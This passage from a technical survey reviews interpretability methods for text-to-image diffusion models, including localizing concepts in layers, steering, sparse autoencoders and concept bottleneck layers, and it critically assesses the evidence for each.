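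Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, found no equivalent of this single location in SDXL or DeepFloyd, which use different text encoders. So they gave a few neighbouring cross-attention layers a prompt without the artist's name and gave the other layers the full prompt. They repeated this for each group of neighbouring layers, looking for the group where the change removed the style.

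In Stable Diffusion 1.5, two layers starting at layer 8 controlled style, and two starting at layer 6 controlled objects. In SDXL, which has 70 cross-attention layers, a small group starting at layer 45 controlled style and another starting at layer 15 controlled objects. A version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on Midjourney images kept the original locations. In DeepFloyd, however, the layers that controlled facts varied with the prompt. Pictures of the British monarch depended on layers from 6 onwards, and pictures of the US president depended on layers from 12 onwards.

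These results seem to conflict because the experiments measure different things. Most cross-attention layers in the U-Net appeared unimportant in causal tracing, whereas a few of them were decisive in prompt swapping. Causal tracing tests whether restoring a single layer can bring back a concept when the rest of the network has received corrupted text. If two cross-attention layers each supply half of a style, restoring one may not be enough. Prompt swapping shows only where a word enters the network, as in the experiments by Staniszewski and colleagues on text inside images.

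### Weights that help and weights that hinder

A layer may contain millions of weights with different effects. Nguyen, Phan and Doan (2024), in *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models*, therefore scored individual weights. They define a function $J$ that measures how strongly the model expresses a concept and estimate how much $J$ would fall if a weight $w_i$ were zero:

$$\alpha_i \approx w_i \frac{\partial J}{\partial w_i}$$

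If a weight is 0.5 and the slope of $J$ with respect to it is 0.2, its score is their product, 0.1, and removing the weight should lower $J$ by about that much. A weight of −0.4 with a slope of 0.3 has a score of −0.12, so removing it should raise $J$. This approximation avoids testing every weight separately, but it ignores how weights interact.

In Stable Diffusion 1.4, Nguyen and colleagues set the top 0.1% of positive weights to zero for each of ten objects. For "parachute", the share of images that a classifier recognised fell from 96.2% to 2.0%. Their conclusion that a small number of weights store the knowledge has good support, at least for ordinary prompts. But accuracy on the other nine objects fell by between 3 and 14 percentage points, depending on which object they removed, so their claim that removing these weights leaves other concepts unaffected is too strong. Removing Rembrandt's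 style could also affect Caravaggio's, and they suggest that the two styles share some weights.

Removing negative weights had the opposite effect, raising the share of recognisable cassette players from 7.2% to 27.6% and that of chain saws from 69.0% to 98.2%. This suggests that the model had learned more about these objects than its images showed. But the same classifier selected the five reference photographs that guided each change and scored the results, so the figures may partly reflect its biases.

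### Choices that the prompt leaves open

The methods so far mostly trace concepts that the prompt mentions. "A photo of a person" doesn't specify the person's gender, age or race, so the model has to determine them. Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) looked for the layers where this happens in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* They generated images from such prompts, used a classifier to label them, and trained probes to predict the labels from each layer's activations.

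Probes worked better on activations taken after self-attention than after cross-attention. Zaleska and colleagues suggest that the choice begins in the random starting noise. One part of the image might hint at a hairstyle and another at lipstick, and self-attention would combine these hints into a consistent person.

To test this, they steered Stable Diffusion 1.5 by adding a vector, taken from the probe, to the activations of a few layers. They also fine-tuned the two kinds of layer. The table shows how far the mix of people in the images was from the target mix, so lower is better.

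| Intervention | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 |
| Steering after cross-attention | 0.365 | 0.612 | 0.428 |
| Steering after self-attention | 0.085 | 0.273 | 0.298 |
| Fine-tuning cross-attention | 0.535 | 0.681 | 0.449 |
| Fine-tuning self-attention | 0.463 | 0.770 | 0.524 |

Steering clearly works better after self-attention. Fine-tuning gives a less tidy result, since self-attention does better on gender and worse on age and race.

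Zaleska and colleagues also argue that the model uses one mechanism to follow an explicit instruction and another to choose an attribute the prompt leaves unspecified. Their evidence is that probes can distinguish the two cases. A probe was 62% accurate (chance is 50%) at distinguishing images made with "a photo of a man" from those in which the model had drawn a man unprompted. For dark hair, the accuracy was 89%. But the prompts themselves differ, and the probes might succeed by detecting a trace of the extra words in the activations, so the result doesn't establish that there are two mechanisms.

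In SDXL, they steered 100 images of "the USA president" towards Barack Obama. Steering the 20 self-attention layers that had the best probes succeeded in 83% of images, compared with 51% for 20 random layers and 91% for all 70. Steering all 70 layers damaged the images much more, reducing their similarity to the originals to 0.78, compared with 0.89 for the chosen 20. SDXL sometimes generates Obama for this prompt without steering, so some of the 51% may not be due to steering.

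### Why a successful edit is weak evidence of location

Many of these studies support a claim about where a concept is located by editing that place and observing the expected change. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) shows how this reasoning can fail, using truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a language model with 1,024 attention heads. Wang and Veitch used probes to find the 16 heads that best predicted whether an answer was true. Adding steering vectors at those heads made the model's answers more truthful, and had a much larger effect than adding them at 16 random heads. By the usual standard, this result would show that truthfulness is located in the 16 heads the probes picked out.

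They then used training to find the best edit for a given set of heads. At the chosen heads, this worked about as well as fine-tuning the whole model, and it often worked just as well at random heads. Of 24 heads picked at random, five each matched the fully fine-tuned model when edited alone, and none of these five had high probe accuracy. The chosen heads had probably looked special because the original steering vectors came from the same activations as the probes. Where a probe does badly, a vector calculated from those activations is likely to be poor too.

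An earlier study of language models, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), directly compared causal tracing with editing. Its editing method scored above 96% at changing facts in every layer of GPT-J except the last. Since edits work at nearly every layer, we can learn little about a layer from a successful edit there.

The logical point applies equally to image models. A successful edit shows that a place can influence the output, but many places in a large network can do so. The experimental result may not carry over as fully, because the prompt enters a U-Net through a known set of cross-attention layers. Some places could therefore matter more than others for concepts that the prompt names.

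The failed edits in the other 11 layers of Stable Diffusion's text encoder support that possibility. But Basu and colleagues used the same simple formula at every layer, and a trained edit might have succeeded where the formula failed. The comparison with random layers in SDXL has a similar weakness, because Zaleska and colleagues took their steering vectors from the same probes they had used to rank the layers. Fine-tuning is closer to Wang and Veitch's test because it searches for weights that work. With fine-tuning, self-attention layers lost their advantage for age and race. This result is only suggestive, since fine-tuning was not very effective in either kind of layer.

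*Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026) ranks components by their estimated effect on a description of the model's activations, then swaps the outputs of the top 4 to 32 components between two generations. Each resulting image moves towards the one that supplied the swapped outputs. Swaps of randomly chosen components serve as a baseline. The swapped activations come from real generations, so this test avoids the artificial values used in some others. It doesn't rule out that a trained edit elsewhere in the model would work equally well.

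A more demanding test would be to train the best edit at the proposed place and at many random places of the same size, and to disable each place in turn to see whether the concept depends on it. Researchers increasingly have software for running such experiments together. The DreamReader toolkit by Prakash and colleagues supports recording, patching, disabling and steering in one interface, and can also transfer activations between two models.

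How much this matters depends on the purpose. Someone who only wants more balanced pictures of people can use the layers that give the best results with the least damage, even if other layers would also work. But finding a layer that corrects an error isn't enough to diagnose its cause. If strengthening one cross-attention layer turns the pizza blue and leaves the table brown, the colour error may still have started in the text encoder.

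## Splitting activations into sparse features

A network's designers fix its layers and attention heads before training, so there is no particular reason for each concept to end up in one of them. Researchers who use sparse autoencoders start instead from the idea that a concept is a direction, meaning a pattern of values across many neurons (the individual numbers in an activation), and that every neuron takes part in many patterns. If so, the same neuron may respond to pizzas, plates and bicycle wheels, and researchers have to separate the patterns before they can interpret them.

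This idea is called superposition. A layer with 1,280 neurons has room for only 1,280 directions at right angles to one another, but vastly more that are almost at right angles. A network can therefore represent more concepts than it has neurons. Because these directions overlap slightly, the concepts interfere with one another. The interference stays small as long as few concepts are active at once, which is plausible for images, since a single picture usually contains only a few of the concepts a network can represent.

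### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that tries to undo this mixing. Researchers train it on stored activations and leave the image model itself unchanged. Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, used a common form for their study of SDXL Turbo. An encoder turns the activation $h$ into a long list $s$ of feature strengths:

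$$s = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{act}})\big)$$

The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has one row per feature and gives each feature a score, and the two vectors $b$ are learned offsets. TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the others to zero. ReLU then sets any remaining negative scores to zero. A decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up the feature directions $f_i$, which are the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, in proportion to their strengths:

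$$\hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,s + b_{\text{pre}} = \sum_i s_i f_i + b_{\text{pre}}$$

Training lowers the loss

$$L = \|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \alpha\,\|h - \hat{h}_{\text{aux}}\|^2$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second lets dead features, which are no longer active on any input, keep improving. It measures how well a group of dead features could reconstruct the activation, and its weight is $\alpha = 1/32$. Other SAE designs replace the fixed $k$ with a penalty on the strengths, a learned threshold, or a limit that applies to a whole batch of activations.

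The SAE learns its features without concept labels. People name the features afterwards, usually by looking at the images that activate each one most strongly.

As an example, suppose a layer has three neurons and its SAE has four features. Let $k = 2$, let the encoder use the same directions as the decoder, and let all offsets be zero. While the model draws a blue pizza, one position in the image has the activation (2, 0.2, 3).

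| Feature | Direction | Score | Strength after TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza | (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Table | (0, 1, 0) | 0.2 | 0 |
| Blue | (0, 0, 1) | 3 | 3 |
| Plate | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 1.36 | 0 |

"Plate" scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 1.36 although there is no plate, because its direction overlaps with the "pizza" direction. TopK discards it. The decoder returns 2 × (1, 0, 0) + 3 × (0, 0, 1) = (2, 0, 3), so the squared error is 0.2², or 0.04.

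To remove the blue, a researcher can subtract 3 × (0, 0, 1) from the original activation, which leaves (2, 0.2, 0). Starting from the reconstruction would lose the 0.2 that the SAE missed, so Surkov and colleagues add and subtract features directly.

Researchers usually report reconstruction quality as explained variance. It is 100% for a perfect reconstruction and 0% for one that is no better than always guessing the average activation.

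### What the features do in SDXL Turbo

SDXL Turbo, which can produce an image in a single step, has a U-Net with 11 blocks that contain cross-attention. Surkov and colleagues switched these blocks off one at a time, judged the damage by eye, and chose the four that mattered most. For each of the four, they trained an SAE on the difference between the block's output and its input, so that the features would represent what the block adds. The training data came from 1.5 million captions, each of which gave a 16 by 16 grid of vectors per block, for a total of 384 million vectors per block. Each vector had 1,280 numbers, and each SAE had 5,120 features.

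| Block | Place in the U-Net | Apparent role |
|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | Shrinking half | Overall composition |
| mid.0 | Middle | Unclear, perhaps abstract relations between parts |
| up.0.0 | Enlarging half | Local details |
| up.0.1 | Enlarging half | Colour, texture and style |

Users of SDXL already called down.2.1 the composition block and up.0.1 the style block. These roles also fit the finding by Basu and colleagues that different groups of layers in SDXL control objects and style.

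Surkov and colleagues tested individual features in three ways. They added a feature inside a hand-drawn region, for example to give a pirate's face a tiger's texture. They also turned features up or down where they were already active. In a picture of a sloth in a tuxedo at a barbecue party, turning down one composition feature removed a string of lights, and turning down another changed the suit. Finally, they gave the model an empty prompt and switched off all but one feature in a block. Features from down.2.1 often produced recognisable objects, while those from up.0.1 produced something like a swatch of material.

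GPT-4o wrote a caption, such as "Eyewear: glasses and sunglasses", for each down.2.1 feature after seeing ordinary images that activated it. The captions had an average CLIP similarity of 0.21 to the images that activated the feature most and 0.19 to the empty-prompt images, compared with 0.12 for random images. GPT-4o had never seen the empty-prompt images, so their similarity to the captions is good evidence that many of the features help to produce what their captions describe. In the other three blocks, the features had subtler effects and GPT-4o's captions were unsatisfactory.

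The features were less reliable as detectors. Surkov and colleagues generated images from the 100 prompts closest to each feature's caption, and the feature was active somewhere in the image only 60% of the time, compared with 6% for the random baseline. Some misses may come from poor captions or from images that didn't follow their prompts.

The RIEBench benchmark compares editing an image through features with other editing methods. The model generates two images from the same starting noise, with prompts that differ in one respect, such as "a cute little bunny with big eyes" and the same phrase with "pig" instead of "bunny". Segmentation software outlines the animals. The feature-based method then finds which features account for a larger share of the activation in the pig than in the bunny, and which account for a larger share in the bunny. It generates the bunny again, adding the pig's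 features and subtracting the bunny's. A good edit makes the result match the pig prompt better while changing the original image as little as possible.

The benchmark has 296 pairs of prompts in nine categories. For a given amount of change to the original image, edits made with SAE features matched the new prompt better than edits made with individual neurons in eight categories. They also did better than a simple baseline that transfers the activations without an SAE. The exception was deleting objects, where the object, such as a laptop on a lion's desk, often reappeared elsewhere in the picture, probably because the prompt still mentioned it and the edit affected only one region.

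The simple baseline was also highly effective, and the SAE's edits came closer to the baseline's as Surkov and colleagues transferred more features. The practical advantage of an SAE is therefore that it can transfer part of an activation, such as a texture, and leave the rest.

They also counted which blocks supplied the selected features. Most features for colour, material, background and style came from up.0.1, and most for other edits came from up.0.0. Few came from down.2.1, despite its strong effects in the hand-made interventions. These counts partly reflect the selection rule, which picks features whose activity differs most between the two images and doesn't measure their effects.

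The features also worked without retraining in SDXL Turbo's four-step mode and in ordinary SDXL, which takes 20 steps or more. Ordinary SDXL needed one adjustment, because adding a feature equally to the runs with and without the prompt has little effect under classifier-free guidance. When Surkov and colleagues added the tiger-texture feature equally to both runs, the texture was invisible even at double strength, so they added the feature to the run with the prompt and subtracted it from the other. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi, 2025) uses SAEs to study how concepts develop over the diffusion steps.

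### A harder case: FLUX

Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs on FLUX.1, a diffusion transformer with 12 billion parameters. At first, the SAEs explained over 60% of the variance even though more than 99% of their features were dead, which shows that an SAE can explain much of the variance with almost no usable features. Most of the variation in the activations lay along a few dozen directions, and the surviving features were concentrated there. Rescaling the activations so that they varied equally in all directions reduced the share of dead features to below 30%.

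For the rescaled version, a vision-language model described what each feature's most strongly activating images had in common, then judged whether individual images fitted the description. SAE features scored better than neurons overall, although a few neurons scored extremely well. A simpler method, which uses stored activations as its directions instead of learning them, scored about the same as the SAE. When the researchers inspected the features themselves, they found a difference that the automatic score did not reflect. The SAE's features tended to represent concrete things such as hats and faces, while the simpler method's tended to represent colours, textures and regions.

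Steering worked only when the prompt already suited the feature. A feature for anime style changed the image for "A cartoon" but had no effect on "A person". Applying features at every denoising step caused visible artifacts, so Shabalin and colleagues applied them only during the first five of seven steps. Subtracting a feature sometimes worked, but only to remove small details. Surkov and colleagues had more success with FLUX by adding a feature to the output of every layer from the 18th onwards, whereas Shabalin and colleagues mostly steered at layer 18 only. Both groups' evidence consists mostly of example images, so it's hard to say how often either approach works.

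### Finding rare attributes without a list

A person browsing thousands of features will probably notice the common or striking ones. *RAIGen* (Sreelatha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ranks features automatically to find attributes that a model represents but rarely generates for a given prompt. Methods such as SAeUron instead start from a concept that someone wants to remove.

RAIGen uses a nested design called a Matryoshka SAE, after the Russian dolls. A coarse group of 2,048 features has to reconstruct the activation without help, and the rest of the 20,480 features add detail. The loss adds up the errors at each level, with weights $\alpha_i$:

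$$L = \sum_i \alpha_i\,\|h - \hat{h}^{(i)}\|^2$$

An ordinary SAE tended to break concepts into fragments. For example, one of its supposedly rare features responded to a right eye and another to a left eye. The coarse group of a nested SAE keeps broad concepts together more often, so RAIGen searches only that group.

For each prompt, the researchers generate 5,000 images and train a new SAE on activations from the middle of the U-Net. They then score each coarse feature:

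$$\text{score}_i = d_i\,(1 - \nu_i)$$

Here $\nu_i$ is the share of images in which the feature is active, and $d_i$ uses CLIP to measure how far the images that activate it are from the average image. Both range from 0 to 1 after rescaling. Suppose that, for "a photo of a doctor", a feature for women has $\nu = 0.05$ and $d = 0.8$. Its score is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. A feature for white coats with $\nu = 0.9$ and $d = 0.5$ scores 0.05. A meaningless feature that is active in a few unrelated images, with $\nu = 0.01$ and $d = 0.1$, scores about 0.10.

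The second factor, rarity, isn't enough on its own. When Sreelatha and colleagues ranked SDXL's features for the doctor prompt by rarity only, about 63% had no recognisable meaning. With the combined score, 20% had no recognisable meaning, and the attributes represented by the others appeared in 15% of images on average.

Across ten occupations, the attributes appeared in about 20% of images from both Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL. In a check, 25 people counted matches in sets of ten images. Averaged over six attributes, the counts ranged from 0.7 for chief executives to 2.6 for sheriffs. The attributes are "rare" only in a relative sense, since a hundred images would usually contain several examples of one. RAIGen's main contribution is to pick out attributes nobody had thought to count. For "a photo of an assistant", for example, it found cats and dogs, which appeared in 15% of SDXL's images.

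Sreelatha and colleagues looked for unusual groups of images without using activations, by clustering images with CLIP and naming the smallest clusters. Across six occupations, the attributes found this way appeared in 30% to 69% of images, compared with 13% to 25% for those found by RAIGen. The clusters often mixed several attributes, so it was hard to tell what made each one unusual.

Sreelatha and colleagues also added the discovered attributes to the prompts, and the attributes appeared more often in the images. This confirms that the model can produce them, but it doesn't test whether the features help produce them, because only the prompt was changed. RAIGen can't find a group of people or a style that the model never learned to represent. On FLUX, more of the high-scoring features were hard to interpret, possibly because the researchers had chosen a less suitable layer.

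### Choosing the concepts first

Researchers who already know which concepts they care about can assign features to them before training. El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, did this with the output of a text encoder in Stable Diffusion 3.5. They wrote about 1,500 prompts from a list of concepts such as blond hair, sitting on a horse or holding a gun. Each concept has ten numbers. In a prompt that contains the concept, these ten numbers take learned values, which are the same for every such prompt. In all other prompts they are zero. Training finds the values and a decoder $W$ that minimise

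$$L = \|X - W\sigma(Y)\|$$

where $X$ contains the text encoder's vectors for all the prompts, $Y$ contains the concept numbers, and $\sigma$ is a simple function such as ReLU. There is no need for an encoder, because the researchers wrote the prompts and know which concepts each one contains.

To change brown hair to blond, they set the ten numbers for brown hair to zero, fill in those for blond hair, and pass the decoded vectors to the image model. They tested this on combinations of hair, eyes and setting that were absent from training. They inspected more than 50 images, and the hair changed correctly in all of them. They note that hair colour may be an easy case and that other parts of the picture sometimes changed too.

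Every feature in a supervised SAE has a name from the start, but the SAE can't discover concepts that the researchers didn't choose in advance. Without a feature for wheelchairs, it can't reveal that a model associates disability with them, and it would miss RAIGen's cats and dogs for the same reason. The version without an encoder also can't detect a concept in a new activation.

The choice of list can also hide errors. If "blue", "pizza" and "table" are separate entries, "a blue pizza on a table" and "a pizza on a blue table" have the same concept numbers, so the decoder returns the same vectors for both. Entries such as "blue eyes" avoid this by naming the combination, but a list can't include every combination of colour and object.

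### Tests with known answers and random directions

An SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding the right directions. In the toy layer, the activation (1.2, 1.6, 0) equals 2 × "plate", but it also equals 1.2 × "pizza" plus 1.6 × "table". Both descriptions use at most two features and have no error, so we can't tell from the reconstruction which is true.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested how serious this problem is using artificial activations. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and formed each activation by adding about 20 of them. They then trained four SAE designs, each with the correct number of features and sparsity, and checked how many of the original directions each had learned.

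When all directions were equally common, the TopK design recovered 99.9% of them. The other three (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) recovered almost none, despite explaining about 67% of the variance. In a more realistic version, where some directions were common and many were very rare, all four explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others only 7% to 9%. The recovered directions were mostly common ones.

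This is somewhat reassuring for the SDXL Turbo and FLUX studies, which used TopK, and less so for RAIGen, which uses a Matryoshka SAE to look for rare attributes. In their own toy test, Sreelatha and colleagues found that the least active features usually did correspond to rare directions. The two results are compatible, because the features an SAE learns may be a good guide to what is rare even if many other rare directions never get a feature. An auditor can therefore take RAIGen's discoveries seriously, but its list of rare attributes may be incomplete.

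The artificial test may be harsher than real use. It had 32 features per dimension, compared with 4 in the SDXL Turbo study and 16 in RAIGen. Its directions also occurred independently of one another, whereas real concepts such as pizzas and tables tend to appear together.

In a second set of tests, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions that kept some parts random, using activations from two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. One version fixed the feature directions at random values. Another let each direction move only slightly, keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. A third fixed the encoder at random values, so chance largely determined when each feature was active. The table shows the results for BatchTopK SAEs on one layer of Gemma. A probing score of 0.5 is chance level.

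| SAE | Explained variance | Predicting a concept from one feature | Editing a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random values | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The last column measures whether changing features can, for example, move Paris to Japan in the model's answers without changing the language Parisians speak. On an automatic test of how easily people could interpret the features, the trained SAE scored 0.90 and the SAE with directions near random values scored 0.88.

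Korznikov and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they describe the partly random SAEs as matching the trained ones. Across their repeated runs, the trained SAEs were significantly better at explaining variance in all 30 comparisons, at predicting concepts in 21 of 30 and at editing in 20 of 30. The partly random SAEs could also still learn, since a minimum cosine similarity of 0.8 lets up to 36% of a direction's squared length differ from its starting point. But raising the minimum to 0.95, which cuts that share to about 10%, lowered the editing score only from 0.73 to 0.68. High scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own concepts, because with tens of thousands of directions to choose from, some will suit a given concept by chance.

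The same explanation could apply to image editing. On RIEBench, SAE features transferred visual properties better than neurons did, but the comparison didn't include an SAE with random directions. The SDXL Turbo and FLUX studies compared SAEs with neurons and other unmodified alternatives, and Sreelatha and colleagues compared theirs with clustering and an ordinary SAE. Korznikov and colleagues made a small comparison of trained and random features on CLIP's image encoder. Some trained features at two of the four layers looked clearer than random ones, but many at the other two layers were ambiguous. None of their experiments used a diffusion model. Running RIEBench with partly random SAEs would be a direct way to test whether the explanation applies to image editing.

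Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the usual tests, not a verdict on SAEs. Defenders of SAEs can also point out that images SDXL Turbo generated from empty prompts matched captions written from other pictures. This shows that the features have predictable effects, which is useful for editing whether or not the model itself uses the same divisions.

### Whether retraining finds the same features

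If an SAE uncovers concepts that are really in the model, training it again should produce much the same features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) reports that Paulo and Belrose found substantially different features in SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points.

Ghosh and colleagues varied the amount of training data instead. They trained SAEs on activations from three language models, Gemma-2-2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B, and paired the features one to one with those of a reference SAE trained on 500 million activations. For one SAE design on Gemma, only 2% of the features matched closely after training on 5 million activations, and 29% after 50 million. Reconstruction quality came close to the reference SAE's much earlier, and smaller training sets sometimes gave higher interpretability scores. Someone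 checking only these usual scores would therefore not have known that the features were still changing.

Defenders reply that the differences may be less serious than they look. Ghosh and colleagues cite Lan and colleagues, who found that different SAEs cover similar spaces even when their individual features differ. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features contribute little to reconstruction and belong to small groups that do reappear after retraining. In the toy layer, one SAE might learn "pizza" and "table" while another learns "plate" and "table". The two SAEs would cover the same space with different features, since any activation made from one pair can also be made from the other if negative strengths are allowed.

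That reply works better for groups of features than for single ones. Removing a whole style may only require the right space, but labeling feature 2,301 and attributing a fault to it requires that particular feature to mean something. Korznikov and colleagues make a similar point, noting that people usually label and steer features individually.

The image studies trained their SAEs on very different amounts of data. Each SDXL Turbo SAE was trained on 384 million vectors, close to the reference in the language-model study, while those for FLUX were trained on about 30 million. RAIGen's 5,000 images give about 16 million vectors per prompt, many from neighbouring steps of the same image. Sreelatha and colleagues found that nine of RAIGen's top ten features stayed the same when they replaced CLIP with another image encoder, but they used the same SAE. Training a second SAE and checking whether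 the same attributes rank highest would better test whether a rare attribute belongs to the image model or to one SAE training run.

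## Building a layer of named concepts into the model

Every method described so far starts with a finished model and looks for concepts in its images or activations. Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models*, argue that such a search can't guarantee that the model relies on what the search finds. A probe can succeed on activations that the model doesn't use, and a search for meaningful directions can fail because training never required the model to represent the concept. Ismail and colleagues instead choose the concepts first and train the model with a layer whose units stand for them.

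The idea comes from image classifiers. A concept bottleneck classifier for birds first predicts named attributes, such as a black bill or white underparts, and then predicts the species from those attributes alone. If it gets the bill colour wrong, a person can correct that entry and see whether the predicted species changes. This approach is harder to apply to generators because a hundred attributes, which may be enough to identify a species, are far too few to reconstruct a photograph.

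### Two vectors per concept and a free channel

In the diffusion version, Ismail and colleagues place the concept layer just after the middle block of the U-Net. The blocks before it produce an activation $h$. For each concept $i$, a small network turns $h$ into two vectors, $w_i^+$ for "present" and $w_i^-$ for "absent". Another network reads the pair and predicts the probability $\hat{c}_i$ that the concept is present. The layer then mixes the two vectors:

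$$w_i = \hat{c}_i\,w_i^+ + (1-\hat{c}_i)\,w_i^-$$

The enlarging half of the U-Net receives these mixtures and one extra vector, the free channel, which can carry anything not covered by the listed concepts.

Training minimises the sum of three losses:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha L_{\text{con}} + \beta L_{\text{orth}}$$

The task loss is the usual denoising error. The concept loss penalises wrong probabilities, so it needs training images with concept labels. The orthogonality loss is the average absolute cosine similarity between the free channel and each concept's mixture, and is meant to stop the free channel from duplicating the named concepts. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much the concept and orthogonality losses count.

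Suppose a model of faces has a unit for "smiling", with $w^+ = (4, 1)$ and $w^- = (0, 3)$, and predicts a probability of 0.25 for the face it is drawing. The mixture is 0.25 × (4, 1) + 0.75 × (0, 3) = (1, 2.5). To make the face smile, a user replaces 0.25 with 1, which changes the mixture to (4, 1). The other concepts and the free channel keep their values, and the enlarging half predicts the noise from the altered set. The user doesn't have to search for a direction or choose a steering strength.

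El Harzli and colleagues also fix their concepts in advance, but their supervised SAE works on the text encoder's output and leaves the image model unchanged. The approach here trains the denoiser to work with the concept layer.

### How often the switch works

To measure steering, Ismail and colleagues trained separate classifiers to recognise each concept, with at least 98% accuracy on real photographs. For each concept, they collected 1,000 starting points that produced images without it, according to the classifier. They then switched the concept on, generated the images again and counted how many now contained it.

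The diffusion model with the concept layer switched a concept on in 14.8% of attempts for ten bird concepts, compared with 2.7% for classifier-free guidance. For forty face concepts, the figures were 12.6% and 5.1%. The concept layer is clearly better in relative terms, but it still failed in about 85% of attempts. Classifier-free guidance did surprisingly poorly, given that most text-to-image systems depend on it to follow prompts. This may be partly because the test uses only starting points from which the concept didn't appear by itself.

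The concept loss makes $\hat{c}_i$ a good predictor of the concept, but it doesn't make the rest of the network use $w_i$. Likewise, activation A in the toy layer predicted blue perfectly but had no effect on the picture. Setting "smiling" to 1 produced a smile in only 15.1% of the diffusion model's faces, so the enlarging half apparently gets much of its information about smiles from elsewhere.

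Ismail and colleagues tested which parts of the design matter on a GAN, an older kind of generator that makes an image in a single pass. The full design reached 25.6% on eight face concepts. This fell to 11.0% without the concept loss and 19.9% without the orthogonality loss. Removing the free channel lowered it to 16.5% and ruined the images, raising their FID to 44.1 (FID measures the distance between generated and real images, so lower is better). The diffusion model's FID on faces was 9.3 with the full layer and 9.1 without it. Adding the layer therefore reduces image quality only slightly, but only because so much of the picture can pass through the free channel, which has no named concepts.

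They also trained a diffusion model with 155 concepts, covering artistic styles, famous people and fictional characters. The examples show the same scene in several styles. They give no success rate for this model, which is the closest of their models to open-ended image generation.

### Faults that the researchers planted

Ismail and colleagues suggest reading the concept probabilities as an explanation of an image, with the highest ones marking what the model relied on most. To check this, they set two concepts in each of 50 random images and judged by eye whether the results matched those settings. For a diffusion model of coloured digits, 96% did. For a variational autoencoder of faces, 87% did, although the same type of model scored only about 15% in the steering test. Because the images were random, many may have matched before the concepts were set. Reading probabilities as importance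 is also a problem because a probability near zero selects the "absent" vector, which shapes the image as much as the "present" one does.

In their debugging experiments, the researchers trained one model on correct concept labels and another on random ones, and tracked how well each predicted the concepts on held-out images. The model with random labels never did better than chance. In a second experiment, they trained a GAN to generate coloured digits, with correct labels for green and corrupted labels for red. When they plotted the concept probabilities for many generated digits, the distribution for red was visibly wrong. These checks work, but they detect faults in how the concept layer was trained, which a model without concept labels couldn't have. The researchers didn't repair either faulty model.

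An experiment in the paper's appendix is closer to ordinary debugging. SDXL often draws a partly filled cup when the prompt asks for an empty one. Ismail and colleagues collected such failures and fine-tuned SDXL on them until it made the mistake reliably. They then planted two faults in the training data of a concept-layer diffusion model with four concepts. First, they swapped the labels of two painters, Thomas Kinkade and Vincent van Gogh. Second, they added the pictures of filled cups with the label "empty".

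After training, switching on "Kinkade" produced van Gogh's style, and switching on "empty" produced a cup with something in it. The researchers saw from the probabilities that the requested concepts were on, so they concluded that the labels were at fault and that inspecting the training data would confirm it. They point out that with SDXL, a user sees the full cup but can't tell why the model drew it.

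The layer narrows the search here. If the unit for "empty" is on but the cup is full, the request reached the middle of the network, whereas in SDXL the text encoder might have lost the word. But in the steering test, a concept that was switched on usually failed to appear even when its labels were correct, so a full cup is weak evidence of bad labels. The swapped painters are stronger evidence, because it is hard to explain without bad labels why a unit would consistently produce another painter's style. In both cases the researchers already knew the answer. They diagnosed the problem but did not correct the labels, retrain the model or test it again.

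### Adding the layer to a finished model

Training a generator from scratch for every new list of concepts takes a lot of compute. The 155-concept model took 240 GPU-hours on V100 cards. *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* (Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues, 2025) instead freezes a trained generator and trains only a small network inserted in its middle.

This concept-bottleneck autoencoder has an encoder, which turns the activation $w$ into scores for the named concepts plus 40 unnamed numbers, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from them. Its training data are images that the generator makes itself. Another model, such as a classifier or CLIP, labels each image, so there is no need for real photographs at this stage. Training has three goals:

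- The rebuilt activation should give nearly the same image as the original.
- The concept scores should agree with the labels.
- When the researchers change one concept's score, the labelling model should find that concept changed in the new image.

Each yes-or-no concept has two scores, one for "present" and one for "absent". If "smiling" scores −1 for present and 3 for absent, a user switches it on by swapping the two scores. This keeps the scores in their usual range, so the user doesn't have to decide how much to change them.

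With diffusion models, Kulkarni and colleagues use the autoencoder only at the 400 least noisy of the 1,000 noise levels. Earlier in generation, the image is too noisy for the encoder to identify concepts, so the original model handles those steps alone.

They also tried replacing the swap with a search that makes small changes to the activation, up to a fixed limit, until the encoder predicts the desired concept. The search doesn't use the decoder, so they built a second tool without one. This tool, the concept controller, is in effect a probe combined with a search. The table gives the percentage of successful switches in diffusion models.

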